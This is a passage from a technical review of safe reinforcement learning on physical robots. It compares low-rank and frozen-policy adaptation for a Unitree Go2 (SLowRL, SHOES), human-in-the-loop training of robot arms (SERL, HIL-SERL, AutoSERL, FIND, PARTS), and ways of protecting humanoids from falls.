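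At rank 1, $A$ is a single row that combines all the inputs into one number, and $B$ is a single column that sets how much that number changes each output. Suppose the scale is 1, the combined number is 0.5, and $B$ contains 0.2 for one output and −0.4 for another. The outputs then change by 0.1 and −0.2. If the combined number doubles, so do both changes. The correction can grow, shrink or reverse as the inputs vary, but the ratio between the output changes stays the same until the next update.

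The largest layer of the walking policy in *SHOES* has 512 inputs and 256 outputs, so it has 512 × 256 = 131,072 weights. A rank-1 update of this layer needs 512 + 256 = 768 numbers, or 0.6% as many. Rank-1 updates of all four layers would need 1,851 numbers, compared with about 190,000 in the whole policy.

Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the policy is unchanged at first. If both tables started at zero, neither would change, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other.

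A low rank does not limit how large the correction can become, since the numbers in $B$ can keep growing. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the divergence between the original and updated policies for a network with one layer. The bound rises with the rank, the learning rate and the number of updates. In the paper's tests on language models, the policy moved further from the original at higher ranks. The paper offers the bound as intuition, not as a guarantee for deep networks, where small changes in early layers can add up.

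### SLowRL in simulation

In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues applied low-rank adaptation to trotting and jumping on a Unitree Go2. They trained the starting policy with PPO in the IsaacLab simulator. This policy receives instructions about where and when each foot should touch the ground. They froze its weights and added rank-1 updates to every layer of the policy and the critic, which cut the number of trainable parameters by about 99%. Training could also adjust the amount of random noise in the actions.

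During practice, a recovery policy takes over when the software predicts that roll or pitch will exceed a safe limit, and it returns the robot to a steady standing pose. The team trained this policy in simulation with varying masses, friction and pushes. Because its only goal is to get the robot standing again, the same policy works for both trotting and jumping.

Most of the experiments moved the policy from one simulator to another, MuJoCo, which calculates contact with the ground differently and ran in real time, as a physical robot would. The team deliberately used a fragile starting policy and compared SLowRL with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Failures included falls, collisions and violations of joint limits. The table shows the average number of failures per training run over four runs.

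| Method | Failures while trotting | Failures while jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no recovery policy | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Full fine-tuning with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0.0 | 2.0 |

These counts appear to come from simulation, since the physical experiment covered only jumping. Daneshmand and colleagues write that SLowRL had no failures in any run, but its average of 2.0 for jumping means eight failures in four runs. For full fine-tuning with the recovery policy on jumping, they report 27 failures in the text and 17.5 in the table. SLowRL failed much less often by either figure.

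The recovery policy accounts for part of this improvement, because it also reduced failures under full fine-tuning. The rest may come from the low-rank update, but the learning rates also differed, because the team chose the rate that worked fastest for each method (0.01 for SLowRL and 0.001 for full fine-tuning). Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports the same tenfold difference between the best rates for language models. Daneshmand and colleagues suggest that the low rank itself acts as a safety filter, but they did not test it without the recovery policy.

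SLowRL also made the robot's actions smoother. During training, the change in action from one step to the next shrank by 89% for trotting and 36% for jumping, compared with 39% and 6% under full fine-tuning. SLowRL regained its performance in the original simulator 38% sooner for trotting and 55% sooner for jumping.

Adapting the critic was essential. With a frozen critic, the robot never reached a good gait, and the critic's final error was 0.2 instead of 0.007. A critic whose estimates still reflect the old simulator's physics can mislead the policy, as in the downward spiral that As and colleagues found, and freezing the critic prevents new data from correcting those estimates.

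Low-rank updates in every layer worked better than updates in only the output layer or only the first and last layers. They also worked better than a separate network that adds a correction to the policy's action. The policy apparently had to change how it processes sensor readings as well as its final commands.

### An hour of jumping on the physical robot

On the physical Go2, the team compared SLowRL with full fine-tuning with the same recovery policy. A motion-capture system measured the robot's position and speed. In 60 minutes of jumping practice, SLowRL raised the mean reward from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning levelled off near −15. The timing of the robot's ground contacts also came 9% closer to the intended pattern.

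The difference in reward is good evidence that the restricted update learned faster on this task, because the recovery policy protected the robot in both cases. The reward has no natural unit, so the difference does not mean that the robot jumped three times better. Daneshmand and colleagues give no separate failure count for the physical robot, and they compared ranks, critics and layers only in simulation.

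SLowRL acknowledges that its recovery policy depends on tilt limits that people have to set. The boundaries of a safe region learned in simulation did not match the physical robot's. SLowRL also uses PPO, which discards old data, so the robot learns less from each hour of practice than it could.

### A robot that puts on shoes

New equipment can also change a robot's body. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) fitted a Go2 with human shoes, which can improve its grip and protect its feet or the floor. Shoes also change the feet's shape, weight and friction, and effectively lengthen the legs. Using a policy trained without shoes, the robot could still walk in them, but more slowly, especially backwards.

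The team froze this policy and added two corrections. One adjusts the 128 *hidden features*, the numbers that the network calculates just before its output layer. A small network reads the robot's sensors and chooses a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for each feature $h$:

$$h' = (1 + 0.5\tanh\gamma)\,h + 0.5\tanh\beta$$

Since $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1, the formula multiplies each feature by a number between 0.5 and 1.5 and shifts it by at most 0.5, so a feature of value 2 can become anything between 0.5 and 3.5. Because $\gamma$ and $\beta$ depend on the sensor readings, the correction can differ between a leg that carries weight and one that swings.

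The other correction applies to the twelve joint targets $\mu'$ that come out of the network:

$$\mu = W_A\,\mu' + b_A$$

The offset $b_A$ can correct a constant error, such as legs that are slightly too long for the old standing pose, and $W_A$ can rescale or mix the targets. This *linear adapter* does not use the sensor readings, and the formula does not limit the size of its corrections.

Both corrections start with values that leave the policy unchanged. Training updates only 5,560 of the policy's parameters, but it also updates all of the critic's roughly 190,000 weights.

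The limit on the hidden features seems to matter. Without it, the robot learned to avoid falls but walked no faster than before any adaptation. A maximum change of 0.3 was too tight, and 1.0 brought back some of the overcautious behaviour. These results are weak evidence for the chosen value of 0.5, because the team ran each setting only once.

In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) restricted learning on hardware even further. They trained only a new critic and one short list of numbers that the policy uses as a description of the robot's dynamics, and doubled a small humanoid's walking speed in 20 minutes while a robot arm supported it.

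### Waypoints that keep the robot in its area

A robot that practises random speed commands soon walks out of its training area. Tsuruhara and colleagues designed SafeBox to choose the commands so that this rarely happens. It picks a random point in a 3-by-2-metre rectangle and commands the robot to walk towards it at speed

$$v = \min(v_{\text{cap}},\; 2d)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the point in metres and $v_{\text{cap}}$ is a random cruising speed between 0.1 and 1 metre per second. With a cruising speed of 0.6, the robot slows down over the last 30 centimetres. When it comes within 10 centimetres of the point, or after 3 to 8 seconds on the physical robot, SafeBox picks another.

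A straight line between two points in a rectangle never leaves the rectangle, so a robot that walked exactly towards each point would stay inside. A real robot may stumble or drift, but SafeBox recalculates the direction 50 times a second. It also commands random turns, so the next point may lie ahead of the robot, behind it or to one side, and the robot practises walking in every direction.

The policy receives only the speed command, as it did in simulation, and needs no information about the rectangle. During this practice, the robot earns reward only for following the commanded speed and turning rate. When the team kept the earlier rewards for posture and smooth movement, the robot learned to stand still or walk too cautiously.

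### How much speed the robot regained in simulation

The team measured walking at three speeds in eight directions. For each of the 24 combinations, they divided the robot's speed in the commanded direction by its barefoot speed with the original policy, and averaged the results. Flat shoes reduced this score to 67.0%. After 30,000 steps, or ten minutes at 50 Hz, SHOES raised it to 93.5%. The table shows averages over six runs for each method that involved training.

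| Method | Trainable numbers in the policy | Share of barefoot speed |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 67.0% |
| Linear adapter only | 156 | 65.1 ± 8.9% |
| Hidden-feature correction only | About 5,400 | 78.7 ± 10.8% |
| Separate correction network, SAC | About 38,000 | 66.7 ± 0.2% |
| Separate correction network, PPO | About 38,000 | 63.7 ± 8.3% |
| SHOES | 5,560 | 93.5 ± 3.9% |

The linear adapter did not help on its own, but it added almost 15 percentage points when the hidden features could change too. It may have been weak alone because it applies the same formula throughout the stride. *Warp* (Hirschowitz and Ramos, 2026) compared corrections to a frozen policy's actions on four simulated robot-arm tasks. Shifting the actions recovered 21% of the lost performance, shifting and rescaling them recovered 34%, and a more flexible curve recovered 88%. With PPO, however, the best type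 of correction depended on the task.

SHOES also worked with four other simulated types of footwear: curved soles, skates, and geta (Japanese wooden sandals) with one or two supports under the sole. Adaptation raised the robot's speed from between 18% and 39% of its barefoot speed to between 97% and 115%. It also cut the fall rate from 55.4% to 6.3%, although the robot's actions became slightly less smooth.

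Full fine-tuning did much better than the methods in the table, averaging 97.8% on these four types of footwear, compared with 107.3% for SHOES. Most of the recovery therefore did not depend on freezing the policy, but freezing it did give a further advantage within the same 30,000 steps. Scores above 100% are possible because the barefoot robot often walked more slowly than commanded.

### Ten minutes in real shoes

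On the physical Go2, Tsuruhara and colleagues tested walking backwards in flat shoes at a commanded speed of 0.30 metres per second. The robot reached 0.10 metres per second before practice and 0.25 after 30,000 steps. With the original policy and no shoes, it reached only 0.15. Practice therefore seems to have corrected part of the simulation gap as well as the effect of the shoes. The paper does not test a barefoot robot after the same amount of practice, which would have shown how much each correction contributed.

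The robot never left its area during practice, and nobody had to use the emergency stop. However, these results cover one type of shoe, and the speed test covers only one direction and one speed.

In another test, the robot wore shoes and crossed a surface with slots that trapped its bare feet. The team did not report whether the unadapted policy could also cross it in shoes, so the shoes alone may explain the success.

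SHOES has no automatic physical resets, so if the robot falls, training stops until someone puts it back on its feet. This caused no difficulty with flat shoes, but training would be much harder with geta or skates, because the simulated robot often fell in them before adaptation. SHOES suggests adding a safety tether or a policy that gets the robot up.

### What each method changed and measured

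| | SLowRL | SHOES |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The simulator, then the move to a physical robot | The robot's feet, and the move to a physical robot |
| What could change in the policy | One pattern in every layer | 128 hidden features and the final joint targets |
| Limit on the correction's size | None built into the update | On the hidden features only |
| Critic | Rank-1 updates | All weights |
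| Protection during practice | Recovery policy | Waypoints and a manual emergency stop |
| Physical practice | 60 minutes of jumping | 10 minutes of walking |
| Physical result | Reward rose from −19 to −7 | Backward speed rose from 0.10 to 0.25 m/s |
| Physical comparison | Full fine-tuning | No adaptation, and barefoot |

Only SLowRL was compared with full fine-tuning on a physical robot, so it provides better evidence that restricting the update helps on hardware. SHOES tests the two corrections separately in simulation, so its results are more useful for deciding what to restrict. The two experiments' tasks and measurements differ too much to show which method is better.

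In both cases, the old behaviour was still mostly right. The robot wearing shoes could still use all twelve joints, unlike the robot in APRL's frozen-joint test. A small correction may not be enough when the robot needs a different gait.

### Is one direction of correction enough?

SLowRL adapts a policy to a physical robot by adding a separate rank-1 update to every layer. The layers also contain nonlinear functions, so the updates can combine to change the joint targets in many different ways. Daneshmand and colleagues' conclusion that a single rank-1 direction is enough for this adaptation is therefore misleading.

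Their evidence is a simulated comparison of ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8. Rank 1 regained the performance of the original simulator first, after 75 minutes, and the team used that time as the deadline for every rank. This favours rank 1, but the higher ranks still had not overtaken it after 230 minutes. Daneshmand and colleagues think the extra directions mainly added noise to the learning.

Another possible explanation is the size of the updates. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied large policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. It found that the same learning rate can change the policy by very different amounts depending on the form of the correction. When the size of the policy changes was matched, policies with corrections of rank 1, 4 and 64 succeeded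 in 70.3%, 70.6% and 71.1% of trials, respectively.

SLowRL's rank comparison kept all other settings fixed, so the higher ranks may have performed worse only because they needed a different learning rate. SLowRL reduces this problem by dividing the update by $r$. Thinking Machines Lab found that this scaling makes the best learning rate roughly independent of rank, but Guo and colleagues found that the effect of a given rate also changes during training. SLowRL's comparison therefore supports the claim that rank 1 can be enough, but not that it is better than a higher rank.

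The theoretical argument for rank 1 comes from language models. When a model learns only whether each answer was right, each answer provides about one bit of information. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, 320,000 answers provided about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 update had 3 million numbers to store them. A robot, however, receives a reward at every step. If each of the 30,000 steps in SHOES provided one bit, a rank-1 update of its policy would have to store 16 bits per number, so the argument is much weaker for robots.

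Harder changes can need higher ranks. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyngset, Raanaas and colleagues, 2026) started with a simulated arm that could pick up and place an object, and trained it on six other tasks, with 100 runs per setting. Rank 1 was enough for four of them, including opening a drawer and hammering. The other two, putting a ball through a hoop and unplugging a peg, needed a rank of about 2 to 8.

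*Efficient Morphology-Aware Policy Transfer to New Embodiments* (Przystupa, Tang et al., 2025) adapted walking policies to new simulated bodies. Policies generally performed better when more of their weights could change, and updating only one layer required a full-rank update rather than a low-rank one. SLowRL's success with rank-1 updates may therefore depend on updating every layer.

The tests of SHOES also suggest that footwear requires more than one kind of adjustment. The small network that chooses the scales and shifts has layers of 16 units, and a version with 8 units adapted less well. But the number of units is not a rank, and the team ran each version only once. Trying a rank-1 update on a robot in shoes would be a more direct test. Daneshmand and colleagues themselves expect that stairs or debris may require a higher rank.

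## Safe exploration on robot arms and humanoids

A robot arm on a table cannot fall over, and the software can usually stop it without harm. While it moves, though, it can crush an object, bend a connector's pins or strain its own joints. A humanoid, by contrast, stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance, so it falls if its motors switch off or its joints lock in mid-stride.

A humanoid also falls further than a four-legged robot. A fall releases energy $mgh$, where $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ the distance its centre of mass drops. This is about 30 joules for a 12-kilogram four-legged robot that drops 0.25 metres, and about 200 joules for a 35-kilogram humanoid that drops 0.6 metres. A robot twice as large in every dimension weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so its falls release 16 times the energy.

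| | Arm on a table | Small four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of stopping | Usually safe | Usually safe with all feet on the ground | Often a fall |
| Main damage | Crushed objects, bent pins, strained joints | Worn gears, occasional breakage | Hard impacts on joints and exposed parts |
| What interrupts practice | A dropped or jammed object | A fall or the edge of the area | A fall or an automatic shutdown |

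### Limiting an arm's force and reach

The low-level controller determines how hard an exploring arm can push. In *SERL*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) presented software for training robot arms, which learned to insert circuit boards, route cables and move objects in 25 to 50 minutes per policy. They warn that a stiff controller might bend fragile pins, while a very compliant one might move the arm too slowly.

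SERL uses an *impedance controller*, which applies the spring-and-damper formula of a joint's proportional-derivative controller to the hand's position. If the spring's stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and the policy picks a target 10 centimetres below the table's surface, the hand presses on the table with 100 newtons. *Reference limiting* caps the distance between the target and the hand. With a cap of 1 centimetre, the spring force cannot exceed 10 newtons. Action limits on a walking robot are centred on a fixed pose, but this cap moves with the hand, so it doesn't restrict the hand's reach.

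Geometric limits restrict where the robot can reach. For plug insertion, *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets the hand move 3 centimetres from its starting point in each horizontal direction, 16 centimetres down and 1 centimetre up, a box of about 0.6 litres. This keeps the arm away from everything outside the box, but the box has to include the socket, where the plug can still jam.

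### Demonstrations and human takeover

An arm often receives a reward only when it completes the task, and random movements almost never complete a task such as plugging in a connector. Engineers therefore steer the arm through the task about 20 times before training. Each learning update takes half its records from these demonstrations and half from the robot's own attempts. The critic learns that states along the demonstrated route lead to success, so the policy comes to favour them, although the arm can still leave that route.

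*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds human takeover in a system called HIL-SERL. An operator watches the arm and can take control at any step with a three-dimensional mouse. The software stores the operator's actions with both the demonstrations and the robot's own data. In Recovery RL, by contrast, storing the fallback policy's actions instead of the rejected ones spoiled learning. An operator's actions are probably more useful than a fallback policy's because they show how to do the task as well as how to avoid danger.

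The operator should keep corrections short. Long takeovers that end in success make the critic overestimate the value of earlier states, probably because it attributes the operator's success to the policy.

The table shows success rates on three of the tasks.

| Training | Inserting a memory card | Assembling a car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or takeover | 0% | 0% | 0% |
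| 200 demonstrations, no takeover | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on almost every task, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though learning to fit a timing belt took six hours. The human operator controlled fewer of the robot's steps as training progressed, and eventually none. Policies trained only to imitate a similar amount of human data had an average success rate of 49.7%.

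The evidence on safety is less direct. The computer booted after the trained policies assembled its motherboard, so they had not ruined its parts. But the paper gives no contact forces or collision counts. An operator also needs a few tenths of a second to react, which is too long to prevent a sudden impact. To teach an arm to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, the team used 30 demonstrations and no takeovers, because correcting such a fast movement was impractical.

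### One demonstration instead of an operator

HIL-SERL needs a human operator throughout training. Liu and colleagues replaced the operator's corrections with geometric rules based on a single demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, moves a window along the recorded path by one point per step. If the hand is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the window, a motion planner brings it to within 5 millimetres of that point. The software skips this correction if it would pull the hand backwards along the path.

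Another rule frees a stuck arm. The designers mark a safe point $p_0$ on the path and a later point $p_1$, where the held object is in stable contact with its target. At every step, the software finds the point on the path nearest to the hand. If this point lies between $p_0$ and $p_1$ and has moved less than 5 millimetres in 20 steps, the software treats the arm as stuck, moves it to $p_0$ and replays the recorded movement up to $p_1$. Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the software switches all these rules off.

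The table shows how long AutoSERL and HIL-SERL trained before they succeeded in all 50 test trials. The last column gives SERL's success rate after training for as long as AutoSERL. SERL and HIL-SERL each started with 20 demonstrations.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL | SERL's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB connector | 8 min | 6 min | 40% |
| Insert a plug | 8 min | 8 min | 0% |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min | 0% |
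| Hang up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min | 12% |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min | 0% |
| Open a drawer with a hook | 45 min | 45 min | 0% |

The objects started in the same place every time, which favours a method that steers the arm back to one recorded path. When the plug's starting position varied by up to 3 centimetres, AutoSERL still learned more reliably than SERL, but the team kept the interventions on throughout training. A person still had to label each attempt as a success or failure.

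Without the recovery rule, AutoSERL did worse than SERL, because the window could guide the arm into positions where it was nearly stuck. When the team left the rules on in the drawer task instead of switching them off, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. The final plug policy improved on its demonstration, taking 54 steps instead of 99.

The recovery rule, which Liu and colleagues call a safety mechanism, detects lack of progress rather than excessive force. The arm may press against a socket for 20 steps before the rule acts, so the low-level controller still has to keep the force low. The team did not report forces, collisions or damage.

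### Practice for vision-language-action models

An arm can also start with a *vision-language-action model*, a large policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Two systems from 2026 fine-tune one such model, π0.5, on demonstrations, then freeze it and train small corrections to its actions, much as SHOES does for a walking robot.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, call their system FIND. It adds a limited correction $\Delta a$ to the model's action:

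$$a = \mathrm{clip}(a_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\Delta a)$$

At each step, the robot carries out the corrected action only if its estimated value, averaged over ten critics, exceeds that of the original by a set margin. Otherwise, it falls back on the frozen model's action. Unlike a safety critic, these critics estimate task success rather than danger, so the robot may still make a forceful push that often works, even if it slowly wears out the gripper.

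FIND also reduces the work of resetting the scene. Its eight tasks form pairs in which each task undoes the other, such as opening and closing a drawer. A separate AI model identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene and judges from before-and-after images whether each attempt succeeded. The software chooses among the possible tasks, favouring those with the lowest recent success rates.

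Across five training runs, the average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, someone had to rearrange the scene 30 times, or about once every 12 minutes. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven the objects were hard to separate, and in two an object was out of reach. The number of interventions measures human effort, and the paper reports no measurements of force or damage.

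Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, restrict exploration further with a system called PARTS. People identify the parts of a task where the frozen model often fails and choose which movements the robot may learn to correct. The robot practises corrections only in those parts. When it sorts LEGO bricks, for example, training can change only how far the gripper opens, by at most half its range, and the frozen model controls everything else.

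| Task | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Move a cable from one router to another | 50% success | 95% success, after 29 min |
| Sort ten LEGO bricks | 54% of bricks sorted | 82% of bricks sorted, after 17 min |

The times exclude resets and pauses for learning. On the hardest task, putting two earbuds into their case, the success rate quadrupled. The paper reports a combined rise from 32% to 61% for earbuds and LEGO, which appears to be the average of the two tasks. If so, the earbud success rate rose from 10% before practice to 40% after. Each test had only 20 attempts.

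The cable task also shows the risk of changing the whole model. With the same amount of robot practice, the success rate fell from 50% to 20% under a method that kept updating π0.5 itself. The robot sometimes failed to unplug the cable, which it had previously done reliably. The method ran without the human corrections it normally uses.

PARTS needed no human control of the arm during practice. People still checked the success labels for the earbuds and reset the scene when the robot could not, for instance after an earbud fell on the floor. Su and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and they give no data on forces or damage.

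A small correction to a policy helps only if the policy already nearly works. In the HIL-SERL experiments, an earlier method of this type flipped an object in 97% of trials but never succeeded at inserting a memory card or assembling a dashboard. Luo and colleagues attribute the failures to the poor imitation policy that the method was correcting.

Larger fleets can collect more experience without exploring more aggressively. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained a policy to imitate successful attempts shared by up to 96 robots. In the 96-robot run, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The fleet had a fault every 22 minutes, or about one per robot every 35 hours. This rate measures the reliability of the whole system, since the faults did not necessarily come from dangerous movements.

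### A robot arm that supports a humanoid

A humanoid needs protection that also works while it is moving. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu and colleagues attached four elastic ropes to the shoulders of ToddlerBot, a humanoid that is 56 centimetres tall and weighs 3.4 kilograms, and hung it from a UR5 robot arm. A sensor on the arm measures how hard the ropes pull.

The humanoid walked on a treadmill while the arm followed its horizontal movements. The software adjusted the treadmill's speed using the pull on the ropes and the lean of the robot's body, and treated that speed $v$ as the robot's own. The reward was

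$$r = e^{-100\,(v - v_{\text{target}})^2}$$

so a robot that was 0.1 metres per second too slow earned 0.37 instead of 1. If its body pitched too far or the ropes pulled hard sideways, the arm lifted it and started a new attempt.

Over 50,000 steps, the arm came down by 2 centimetres, so the robot had to carry more of its own weight. This schedule worked better than constant support. With the arm always high, the robot learned quickly but relied on the ropes, and its performance collapsed when the arm came down. With the arm always low, the robot fell too often at first to collect good data. When the arm did not follow the robot sideways, it often dragged the robot back.

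The 20 minutes of practice that doubled ToddlerBot's walking speed also made it depend less on the ropes. In tests at 0.15 metres per second, the average vertical force from the ropes fell from 3.7 to 1.0 newtons, or from about 11% of the robot's weight to 3%. Retraining the whole policy worked at first, but performance soon collapsed. The team trained each version three times. The robot was still on the ropes in these tests, so the results do not show how often it would fall without them.

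In another experiment, the humanoid hung from the arm and learned from scratch in 15 minutes to swing its legs and build up momentum. It learned faster when the arm helped by moving in time with the swing. A hanging robot does not need to balance, though, so this result provides little evidence about learning to walk from scratch.

ToddlerBot is also light enough that its falls would release less energy than a typical four-legged robot's. The UR5 can carry only 5 kilograms, so for full-size humanoids Hu and colleagues suggest an industrial arm or an overhead crane with a force sensor. They have not tested either.

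### Learning to walk through hundreds of falls

Without support, a humanoid may fall too often to learn on hardware, even with an efficient algorithm. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained simulated versions of the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids using a successor to CrossQ. Both learned to walk after about 13 minutes of motion but fell about 440 times. If getting up took 7.5 seconds, as estimated for a four-legged robot, the falls would add 55 minutes. The four-legged HoneyBadger fell only 15 times in its fastest office session.

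Faster learning reduced falls, because 99% of them happened before the robot could walk. One improvement used the robot's symmetry. A step to the left mirrors a step to the right, so the software mirrored half of the records it drew from the replay buffer. Without mirroring, the G1 needed 21 minutes instead of 13 and fell 646 times.

Stiffer joints also helped, because they made the effect of each action more predictable. But their position gain of 60 is three times the Go1's in *Grow Your Limits*, so a random jump of 0.1 radian in a joint target changes the commanded torque by 6 newton-metres instead of 2. A setting that reduces falls in simulation may therefore strain a physical robot's motors and gears more. A pattern generator, which had prevented falls in some of the four-legged robot's simulated tests, made almost no difference when the joints were stiff.

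A humanoid can also learn to fall more softly. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the protective policy in *SafeFall* (2025) reduced the highest joint torque by 78% and the contact force by 68%. Vulnerable parts hit the ground in less than 1% of falls, compared with 56% to 99% with other methods. The torque still reached 2.47 times a joint's rated value, but motors can typically withstand three to five times their rated torque briefly.

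Demonstrations also help robots learn to fall. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, which failed to find a useful way to fall. It then trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert performing controlled falls in the same padding as the robot.

A physical humanoid can get up after a fall, but the fall can trigger a shutdown first. *ReLoco* (2026) tested a standing Tiangong 3.0 humanoid with 47 kicks. The robot stayed up five times and fell 34 times with its policy still running, but the other eight kicks immediately triggered its hardware protection. If the same share of STRIDE's 440 falls (8 out of 42) triggered it, shutdowns would interrupt training about 84 times.

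### What carries over from four-legged robots

Methods that learn more from each record transfer most easily to arms and humanoids, because they do not depend on the robot's shape. SERL and FIND reuse old data on arms, as *A Walk in the Park* does on a four-legged robot, and FIND uses ten critics, following REDQ. Methods that restrict movement need more care when transferred to a new robot.

| Idea | On an arm | On a humanoid |
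|---|---|---|
| Small movements around a safe pose | Works as a box of permitted positions, if contact forces stay low | Can prevent the large step needed to stay upright |
| Smaller movements after a surprise | Often safe, but does not release a jammed object | Can cause a fall |
| Fallback policy | Can stop or retreat | Has to balance actively, or soften the fall |
| Small correction to a frozen policy | Works if the policy nearly succeeds already | Worked on ToddlerBot, with support from an arm |
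| Learning from falls | Not needed, but dropped objects need a reset | Practical only if the robot is small or well protected |

Methods for robot arms can work on a humanoid if something else keeps it balanced. In *CLIFT* (2026), a Unitree G1 packs boxes and puts bottles into a cup carrier. The policy chooses joint targets for the arms and hands and sets how fast the body should move and which way it should face. A separate controller, already trained to balance, moves the joints to follow these commands. The policy therefore does not have to learn to balance from scratch, but swaying still affects manipulation because the cameras and hands move with the body. Even a small movement can make a bottle miss its slot.
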